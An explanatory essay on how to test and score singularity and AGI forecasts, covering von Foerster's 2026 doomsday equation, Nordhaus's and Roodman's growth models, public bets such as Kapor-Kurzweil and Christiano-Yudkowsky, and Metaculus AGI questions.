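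The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a different argument in a Business Insider interview cited by The Week. He says people might pass into the singularity without being able to tell when, and compares this to falling into a black hole. To somebody who crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, everything still seems the same.

The comparison works if "singularity" means a point of no return, because whether people can still turn back depends on what would happen if they tried, and they may not find out until long afterwards. It doesn't work for the other meanings. Researchers can investigate whether AI systems are designing their successors without help, and a person with a computer attached to their brain would presumably know. Vinge thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, but he expected the change itself to be faster than any earlier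 technical revolution, so it would be hard to miss.

The argument also doesn't support the claim that the singularity has arrived. If nobody inside can notice the crossing, then Altman and Musk, who are inside with everyone else, haven't noticed it either. Bostrom himself doesn't treat the question as hopeless. He sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current systems, but says they lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as they work. He compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day on the job.

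Eden uses the same horizon differently, to mean that people outside can't see in, so nobody can foresee what happens after the singularity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a short proof of a similar claim in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

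The proof covers the exact decisions of such a machine and implies much less about their results. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy accepts this distinction and quotes several people who thought Vinge had exaggerated. Among them, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would still rule out some futures. Kurzweil likewise says that people have learned a lot about black holes without visiting one.

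If people's ability to predict technology collapsed, forecasters who kept scoring their predictions would notice, because forecasts for the next few months would start to fail far more often than before. When Lifland and colleagues graded *AI 2027* again in August 2026, after Musk and Altman had said that the singularity was here, its forecasts had predicted progress that was too fast but were still useful.

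## Singularity forecasts stated as equations

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity no longer has a finite value. Kurzweil says he uses the word only as a metaphor, but some forecasters have fitted historical data with equations that reach infinity on a calculable date. These forecasts are unusually easy to check because the equations also give a value for every year before that date.

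### How growth can reach infinity on a fixed date

Suppose that a population of size $N$ grows at a constant rate $a$, such as 2% a year. Then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN, \qquad N(t) = N_0 e^{at}$$

When a population grows exponentially, every doubling takes the same time, about 35 years at 2% a year, so the population becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

Now suppose that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, so that it equals $cN$. Then

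$$\frac{dN}{dt} = cN^2, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) = -c, \quad \text{and} \quad N(t) = \frac{N_0}{1 - cN_0t}$$

The denominator of the last fraction reaches zero at $t^* = 1/(cN_0)$, and $N$ becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Since $cN_0$ is the growth rate at the start, a population that starts out growing at 2% a year reaches infinity after 50 years, whereas one that keeps growing at 2% is only 2.7 times its original size by then. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years.

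A growth rate that rises with size doesn't always produce a singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. The philosopher Ord (2026) gives a counterexample in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a quantity whose growth rate equals its own logarithm. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the later ones take roughly 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 of a year and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit. The quantity outgrows every exponential but is still finite on every date. Most of the recent models of AI improving itself use formulas that exclude this case, so Ord thinks they make a true singularity look easier to reach than it is. He also shows that a singularity requires the time needed for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If every new AI system took at least a month to build, AI abilities could become enormous but would never become infinite.

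### Friday 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with a date in its title: "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Animals usually multiply more slowly when they are crowded, because they compete for food. The three authors suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might improve its living conditions and grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted the equation

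$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.990}}$$

where $t$ is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly hyperbolic growth. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives the date as 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and changing its last digit by one would move doomsday by almost four days. But the margin runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032, so the data could not single out a particular Friday in November.

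The table compares the equation with the real population, in billions.

| Year | Equation | Real population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 0.8 too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 18.8 too high |

The historian Alan MacEachern says in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) that the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. During those decades the real population was larger than the equation predicted. MacEachern says it fell below the prediction around 1993, while the mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still above the prediction in 1994. Modern population figures put the crossover in about 1995.

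The growth rate showed much earlier that the forecast was failing. According to the equation, population should have been growing by 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), and had halved by 2020. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the start of the slowdown to about 1963. So from about 1980 the forecast required record growth every year, when growth had already been slowing for more than a decade. Someone who compared only the population totals would have thought the equation was doing well for another fifteen years.

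For the start of 2026, the equation gives a population of 205 billion, about 25 times the real number. The forecast is still wrong if doomsday is moved to 2032, the end of the margin of error. The equation then gives about 15 billion people for 2020, almost twice the real number.

Biology would in any case have made the equation fail shortly before the date. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the world's population. If each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year, but the equation requires faster growth from the end of 2022. This is the same limit Ord describes for AI, since people can't shorten a pregnancy towards zero.

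UA.News describes the model as exponential, but the model predicted an infinite population in 2026, which exponential growth cannot produce. Exponential growth of 2% a year from 1960 would have given about 11 billion people by then, about 3 billion too many.

### What the failure refuted

The paper's subtitle says that the population will approach infinity on this date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". That statement is still true because the date follows from the equation. Popper accepted conditional predictions like this one, but the population didn't keep growing that way, so the outcome couldn't test the prediction.

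The paper also made claims that did fail. It said doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years, because the data had to be extended by only 4%. That 4% is a share of time, the 69 years from 1958 to 2026 divided by almost 2,000 years of history. Over those 69 years, the equation takes the population from under 3 billion to infinity, so the extension was less cautious than 4% suggests.

Their explanation also failed. If having more people to cooperate speeds up population growth, the growth rate should have risen as the population went from 3 billion to 8 billion, but it fell by half. The description of past growth has held up better. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) finds that hyperbolic growth also fits the last 12,000 years, although the figures for ancient populations are partly guesswork.

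People have disagreed since 1960 about whether von Foerster and his coauthors were serious. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* called von Foerster's equations "earnest and scholarly", whereas Roodman thinks they chose Friday the 13th as a joke. They also ran the equation backwards, dated "Adam", a population of one, to about 200 billion years ago, and joked that even astronomers had not proposed a universe that old. So they knew that the equation stopped making sense outside a certain range.

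Von Foerster and his colleagues also proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady by halving the birth rate, which would be pointless if they thought doomsday was inevitable. But they defended their mathematics when Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), in *Doomsday*, debated the paper in the letters pages of *Science*. Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026) calls the defence spirited. Most plausibly, they meant the infinity as a warning and the accelerating growth as a literal forecast. A judge can then ignore the infinity and still mark the forecast wrong, because growth didn't accelerate.

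Head Topics also credits the authors with predicting the solution, since the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That would make the forecast a successful warning. But Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, attributes smaller families to falling child mortality, contraception and the move to cities. These changes would probably have happened without the paper. The population has also kept growing despite the lower birth rate, partly because people now live longer. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

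### Nordhaus's seven tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year and looks for one in economic statistics. He points out that rapid progress in computing doesn't guarantee such growth, because people also need food, energy and other things that computers don't provide.

In his theory, the outcome depends on how easily businesses and consumers can replace other things with information, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computers become 10% cheaper relative to workers. If businesses respond by using over 10% more computers per worker, the elasticity is above 1, and computers take a growing share of total costs. The economy then depends increasingly on the part that improves fastest. If the elasticity is below 1, computers' share shrinks, and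 growth is eventually limited by whatever computers can't do.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that becomes 10% more productive every year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went off the top of his chart after about 70 years. Once capital receives nearly all income, the growth rate in his model is approximately

$$g(t) = h + b\,e^{ht}$$

where $h$ is the 10% improvement in capital and $b$ is a constant that depends on how much people save. This growth rate rises exponentially but is finite on every date. Nordhaus's singularity is therefore one of the cases that Ord describes, in which growth is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity. That is why it needs a threshold such as 20%.

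He then listed seven things that should be happening if a singularity is approaching, and checked them against American data.

| What should be happening | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | Failed |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Failed |
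| Capital receives a growing share of income | Its share rose by almost half a percentage point a year from 2000 | Passed |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Failed |
| The amount of capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly than output | Failed |
| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Software and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passed |
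| Wages grow ever faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Failed |

Five of the seven tests failed, but Nordhaus says the two that passed, on capital's share and information's share, are perhaps the most useful because they depend least on how well statisticians measure prices. Neither result is strong, however. Housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise in capital's share, and computers and similar equipment became a smaller part of all capital between 1990 and 2012.

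Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics miss most of the benefits of digital technology. Nordhaus estimated the value of the time people spend on free internet services and found that including it would raise productivity growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year, which is too little to hide an acceleration.

To get a date, Nordhaus extended the trends that had passed. In his simulation, growth reaches 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was around 40% and rising by 0.47 points a year, so it would reach that level in about 85 years. He gives a date of 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on which years he used to fit the trend. (His summary table instead gives about 100 years from 2015.) The other trend would take more than a century. He calls the exercise "primitive", and a straight line is particularly unsuitable here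 because it assumes that the acceleration he was looking for won't happen.

One of the paper's smaller forecasts can already be checked. Nordhaus expected supercomputers to reach $10^{18}$ calculations per second by 2017, but the first machine officially recognised as reaching that speed did so in 2022. His growth rate was roughly right. The main problem was his starting point of $3.4 \times 10^{17}$, which was about ten times the speed of the fastest computer of 2015. With the correct starting point, the same growth rate gives 2021.

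A more basic limitation is that the model leaves out changes in the rate of innovation. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in the model even though this rate stays constant. The tests therefore check whether improving computers are taking over the economy, not whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. Good's loop could begin inside a few companies and not show up in national statistics for some time.

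Nordhaus published *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in an economics journal in 2021, and *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises its conclusion as no singularity before 2100. Both versions came out before ChatGPT. Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and wanted the tests to serve as a "running scoreboard", so it makes sense to repeat them with newer data.

### Roodman's model of the world economy

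David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, replaced population with the value of everything the world produces each year. His data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and a curve similar to the one from 1960 fits them well. Roodman added random variation to account for shocks such as plagues and wars, so his model gives a range of possible histories rather than a single path.

When Roodman started the model from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In the model, the chance that this would never happen was 1 in $10^{69}$. His updated paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), still gives 2047. He presents this forecast as an "outside view", based only on the long-term record, to weigh against the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

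Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Because the model has erred in both directions, its probability of 1 in $10^{69}$ is hard to take seriously.

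The simple curve can be checked sooner, because it puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037. Output was about $74 trillion in 2019, so reaching that level would require average growth of 11% a year. Growth since 2019 has been closer to 3%. If that continues until the end of 2026, output would then have to grow by about 17% a year to reach $500 trillion in 2037. Output is therefore falling behind this curve, as population fell behind the curve from 1960.

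Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why the old pattern may have stopped. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. But as *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues, the same theory allows growth to accelerate again if extra output leads to extra workers. AI systems that could do people's jobs might have that effect, since companies could buy more of them with their profits. If so, the date when growth accelerates depends on when somebody builds such systems, and 12,000 years of economic data provide very little evidence about that.

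Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. New ideas take time to spread, which is enough to prevent it. When he added natural resources to a version of the model, the economy used them up and collapsed. He takes the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow or shrink dramatically. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and says that modellers expect their equations to stop working before the predicted date.

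The statement that the equation would fail before 2047 gives a judge little to check, because it could fit both an economy that behaved normally until 2046 and one that grew tenfold. A forecast with a threshold avoids this problem. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043, and statisticians could check whether growth reached that rate by then.

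### What the error margins leave out

The margins on these dates are 5.5 years for the population equation, 20 for Nordhaus's extrapolation and 16 for Roodman's model. All three apply only if the chosen equation or trend continues to hold. Roodman says so in a footnote, but readers who see only "2047, plus or minus 16 years" will probably take it as a 95% chance of an explosion by 2063. For a forecaster who thinks there is only a 20% chance that the historical pattern will resume, the chance of an explosion within Roodman's range is 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%.

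Testing an equation on past data doesn't show how probable its forecast is. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne, given the data of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Doomsday hadn't happened, so they measured these errors against the date from their own equation. The shrinking errors therefore show only that the population had kept to the same curve until 1960, not that the forecast was becoming more reliable.

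The failure of the population forecast is not evidence against the singularities that Good and Vinge described, because the equation was for the number of people and had no term for machines or intelligence. Economic growth of 20% a year would not prove them right either. In Nordhaus's model, that growth requires only capital that keeps improving and can easily replace workers, and none of it has to be more intelligent than a person.

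## Turning vague claims into bets and forecasting questions

Nordhaus needed a threshold to look for an economic singularity, and he chose growth of 20% a year. In August 2026 five people bet on whether growth would reach a similar threshold, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win if it doesn't.

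MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so a bet on fast growth breaks even if the chance of it is 20%. Presumably MacAskill thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower. The odds are only a rough guide to their beliefs, because someone who expects explosive growth may also expect to be rich by then and have less use for the winnings.

Most of the clauses close loopholes. The bettors compare output with its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as "persons", even if official statistics start including AI systems. If an early estimate puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. They haven't yet chosen the arbiter who would settle a dispute.

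Despite the bet's title, the winning condition doesn't mention AI, so growth of 15% from any other cause would also count. The bettors probably thought other causes were too unlikely to be worth arguing about, and leaving AI out means nobody has to decide what caused the growth.

### Kapor and Kurzweil's Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Long Bets' *Bet 1*, the stakes are $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Alan Turing hadn't said how long his test should last or how skilled the judges should be, so the two men wrote their own procedure, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002):

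1. Kapor and Kurzweil each sit on a committee or send a representative, and these two choose a third member with a middle-ground view.
2. The committee picks three judges, and three people the judges don't know to compete against the computer.
3. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
4. Each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.

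The computer passes if it fools at least two of the judges and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. The rules exclude judges with brain implants or genetic enhancements, which shows how different Kurzweil thought the 2020s might be.

The rules require at least three trials in a test session but don't say how many the computer must pass. Suppose that a computer imitates people perfectly, so each judge ranks the candidates at random and calls the lowest one a machine. The computer would then pass a single trial 56% of the time. It would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three trials, but only an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee has the power to settle this and should do so before anyone knows the results.

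The rules have already prevented one premature claim. In 2014 some people said the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims. A much easier test would have favored him, but he had already agreed to the harder one.

The bet is still open. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave a computer an 85% chance of passing in time. Two months earlier, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put his chance of being declared the winner at 60%. The different dates may explain some of the gap, but an AI could also be capable of passing the test without ever doing so. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a trader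 argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. The same trader thought Kapor might concede anyway if he believed AI was clever enough.

A bet also needs two willing people. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe challenging Musk to bet on AGI, using a list of tasks that included turning any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. Other experts joined in and the pool grew to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply. His silence is weak evidence about his confidence, since he had many other reasons to ignore the offer.

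### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a disagreement

Unlike Kapor and Kurzweil, who disagreed about a single event, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about how AI progress works in general. Christiano thought progress would be fairly steady in any field where a lot of money was at stake, because many people would already be working on it. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were much more likely, including the one that leads to AGI.

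In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from far less play than earlier programs needed. Yudkowsky suggested that a jump this large falsified Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few people had been competing on that problem, and that he might have given such a jump a 10% chance. He said Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by pointing to single events like this unless Yudkowsky's own view gave them higher probabilities without predicting the uneventful cases less well. When Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge Christiano's view, Christiano named big AI applications that came from clever insights in uncrowded fields.

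This is a reasonable answer, but a single surprise couldn't settle the matter, so the two men needed a list of events to which they gave clearly different probabilities. They struggled to find even one. Yudkowsky named several developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, and offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045.

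Yudkowsky could not have collected if he won, because he expected AI to destroy humanity before the economy had time to grow that fast. Christiano suggested paying him once humanity's end seemed too close to allow four more years of growth, but admitted that paying just before the end, under fairly arbitrary conditions, was unsatisfying. His offer also required both men to feel that automation had caused the growth, a condition the bettors of 2026 wisely left out.

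They finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students have nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. No money was at stake. Instead, Christiano proposed to count the result in bits of credit, treating the two probabilities as exactly 8% and 16%:

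$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, so his forecasts would count for twice as much relative to Christiano's. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, or 10% more weight. The gains are unequal because both men thought gold was unlikely, so its absence would have been only weak evidence about which of them to trust. A commenter objected that doubling anyone's weight was far too much for a question on which neither man had spent much effort, and suggested about 5%, and Christiano largely agreed.

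### What the gold medals settled

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that its AI system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both systems scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results depend on the test conditions. For example, a team of students would do much better if they had several days, or if their leader could submit only the best of six attempts.

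Tao's warning didn't lead to a long argument about whether the medals counted, mainly because Christiano conceded. A market based on the bet, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve "yes" as soon as either bettor acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders had already argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, and Christiano had ruled that it couldn't, because the AI had to exist before the contest. He was therefore judging his own bet, and this worked because he was willing to decide that he had lost.

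Yudkowsky won, but neither forecast was good. His Brier score was 0.71 and his opponent's was 0.85 (lower is better), while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The bet showed that Yudkowsky's forecast about mathematics was the more accurate of the two, but it didn't show that he could predict when AI would learn mathematics.

Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he would raise his estimated probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he also warned that the bet would provide little evidence about his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. Few people had been investing in AI that proves theorems, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so even a large jump there would be compatible with steady progress in fields that attract more investment.

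The result also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest usually has two hard problems but had only one in 2025. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems this easy. An AI could therefore win gold without solving anything hard, and earlier systems had already solved problems as difficult as these five. Both gold-winning systems failed to solve the hard problem. Epoch AI sees their achievement mainly as one of reliability, since they wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission each. In a more typical year, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won.

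Christiano had tried to reduce the role of luck with a separate forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" in any of the contests. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 in certain cases, such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The definition mattered in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6 after working for much longer than the students were allowed. Problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. Without the definition, somebody judging afterwards could easily have chosen problem 6, because few contestants had solved it.

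### The two Metaculus questions on AGI

Metaculus asks its forecasters when the first "weakly general" AI will become publicly known, and when somebody will announce the first general AI system. Both questions replace the undefined word "general" with four tasks. The descriptions of the weak tasks below follow *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*

| Ability | Weak question | Strong question |
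|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in an old chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
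| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American school exam, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |

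A single system must do all four, and it must be unified enough to explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress in a game. Otherwise, a company could bundle four specialised programs and call the result general.

The median forecasts for the two questions have moved in opposite directions. According to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the date for the weak question was once 18 October 2025. That day passed without a resolution, and on 26 July 2026 the median was 23 August 2028. The median for the strong question moved from around 2040 at the end of 2022 to October 2032 in July 2026.

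The list of tasks is the most likely reason that the forecast date for weak AGI slipped by almost three years while AI improved so quickly. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had met three of the four weak criteria, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. AI companies have little commercial reason to make a chatbot play a game from 1984 under the exact conditions that Metaculus requires, so the forecast date depends partly on when somebody tries.

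Even Mollick's three criteria are open to dispute. He named three different models, but the question requires a single model to meet all four conditions. The test that GPT-4.5 passed used five-minute conversations, and people disagree about how demanding the Loebner standard was. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and less than 80% on a larger set designed to be harder to solve with shortcuts. Newer models could surely do better on both, but somebody still has to show that one of them meets all four conditions.

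Our World in Data (2023) reprints the rules for the weak question, which resolves when somebody demonstrates a qualifying system or its developers credibly state that it qualifies. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Manifold reproduces the rules for the strong question, which are similar.

### Naming a judge

A question can name a judge instead of listing tasks. Open Philanthropy suggests giving the judge the forecaster's reasoning, along with examples of what should and shouldn't count.

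In the question about low-energy nuclear reactions, evidence counted as "fairly convincing" if it left the judges, the philosopher Huw Price and the researcher Carl Shulman, more than 50% confident that the technology worked. A forecaster then had to estimate

$$P(\text{yes}) = P(W)\,P(\text{yes} \mid W) + P(\text{not } W)\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } W)$$

where $W$ means that the technology works. Suppose that a forecaster thought it had a 1% chance of working, that the judges would say yes 90% of the time if it worked, and that a false demonstration would fool them 2% of the time. The chance of a "yes" would be 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of this comes from the possibility that the judges are wrong. For very unlikely events, a forecast of a verdict can therefore be mostly a forecast about the judges.

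This problem is smaller for events with probabilities nearer to 50%, and using a panel or requiring written reasons can reduce it. Judges can also die or lose interest before a distant date. Kapor and Kurzweil planned for this by having the Long Now Foundation, which administers their bet, replace either of them with someone who represents his views, using the essays they wrote in 2002.

### Clusters of short-range questions

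Christiano wished that he and Yudkowsky had a bigger portfolio of bets. In a 2020 article, *A Better Crystal Ball*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed something similar for governments. Planners often write scenarios without saying how likely they are, while forecasting tournaments produce accurate probabilities for narrow questions. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested working backwards from each scenario to a cluster of questions that will resolve soon. Together, the answers might show which scenario was coming, though no single answer would.

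As an example with invented probabilities, suppose someone sees a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2035 and chooses three signs to look for by the end of 2028.

| Sign by the end of 2028 | Chance if an explosion is coming | Chance if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads more than half of the research at a major AI company | 80% | 40% |
| A company's progress doubles in speed with the same staff and chips | 50% | 10% |
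| The American economy grows by more than 4% in a year | 30% | 15% |

The initial odds are 1:4. If all three signs appear, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 2, 5 and 2, which gives 5:1, or 83%. If none appears, the probability falls to about 4%. A forecaster who publishes this table in 2026 can't reasonably claim in 2029 that the absence of all three signs means nothing.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent once we know whether an explosion is coming. But a boom in AI investment might produce both the first and third signs, in which case whichever appears later should count for less. The numbers in the table are also opinions, but two people who disagree about them can each write down their own and know in advance which results would bring them closer together.

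Other researchers also want methods like this. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts which research on AI forecasting mattered most, and the panel put checking partly resolved forecasts among the highest priorities.

### Scoring people against each other

Some questions will be answered too late to be useful, and others will never be answered. For example, nobody will observe how much a policy adopted in 2027 changed the chance of a catastrophe in 2100. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed "reciprocal scoring" for such questions in 2021. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups, and each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer. If a forecaster says $x$ and the other group's median is $m$, a simple penalty would be $(x-m)^2$, which the organisers can calculate immediately.

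A forecaster who expects the other group to think carefully and look for the truth should predict its answer best by looking for the truth too. Karger and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers and found that people scored on how well they predicted the other group's answer were about as accurate as people scored against the outcomes.

Reciprocal scoring is less convincing for a singularity. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2040, but expects the other group to say 10% because most forecasters distrust dramatic predictions. The best answer under this rule is 10%. If both groups share a mistake, everyone can score perfectly by repeating it. Outcomes eventually expose such mistakes on questions that resolve, but here there is no outcome to check. The method still gives forecasters a reason to take an unanswerable question seriously,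 and the result is best read as a careful estimate of expert opinion.

### The gap between the proxy and the meaning

A drawback of all the methods that use outcomes is that the checkable question may have a different answer from the one people care about. Chess is an old example. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and correctly predicted that one would overtake the human champion in 1997. But people who had hoped that a chess champion would be intelligent in other ways were disappointed. The forecast was excellent because chess has a standard measure of skill, whereas most AI forecasters have tried to predict "machine intelligence" in general, which has no such measure.

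A proxy can itself be ambiguous. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle-like games that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. A prediction that an AI would score 90% by the end of 2026 could defensibly be judged either right or wrong if it didn't name a harness.

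The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between models, so a judge would have some reason to prefer 62.7%. But choosing the harness doesn't settle what the score means. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, even though one of Astra's scores was nearly perfect and the benchmark has "AGI" in its name. A high score shows that a system can learn this kind of game, but not that it can run a business or choose a research problem.

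Adding more tasks helps, but people can still disagree about which tasks matter and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether, when an AI satisfies the strong question, the market's creator will feel uncomfortable calling it AGI. Traders put the chance at 76%, though there were only a few of them and the outcome depends on one person's feelings. Still, it is sensible to ask this before the strong question resolves.

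Several imperfect proxies rule out more outcomes than a single undefined word does, although they move some of the vagueness from the forecast to the choice of question. Someone who predicts "the singularity by 2035" can count almost any outcome as a success. If they also name five proxies and agree that at least three must come true, many of those outcomes would count as failures. Suppose each proxy has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer about what people meant. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is only about 6%.

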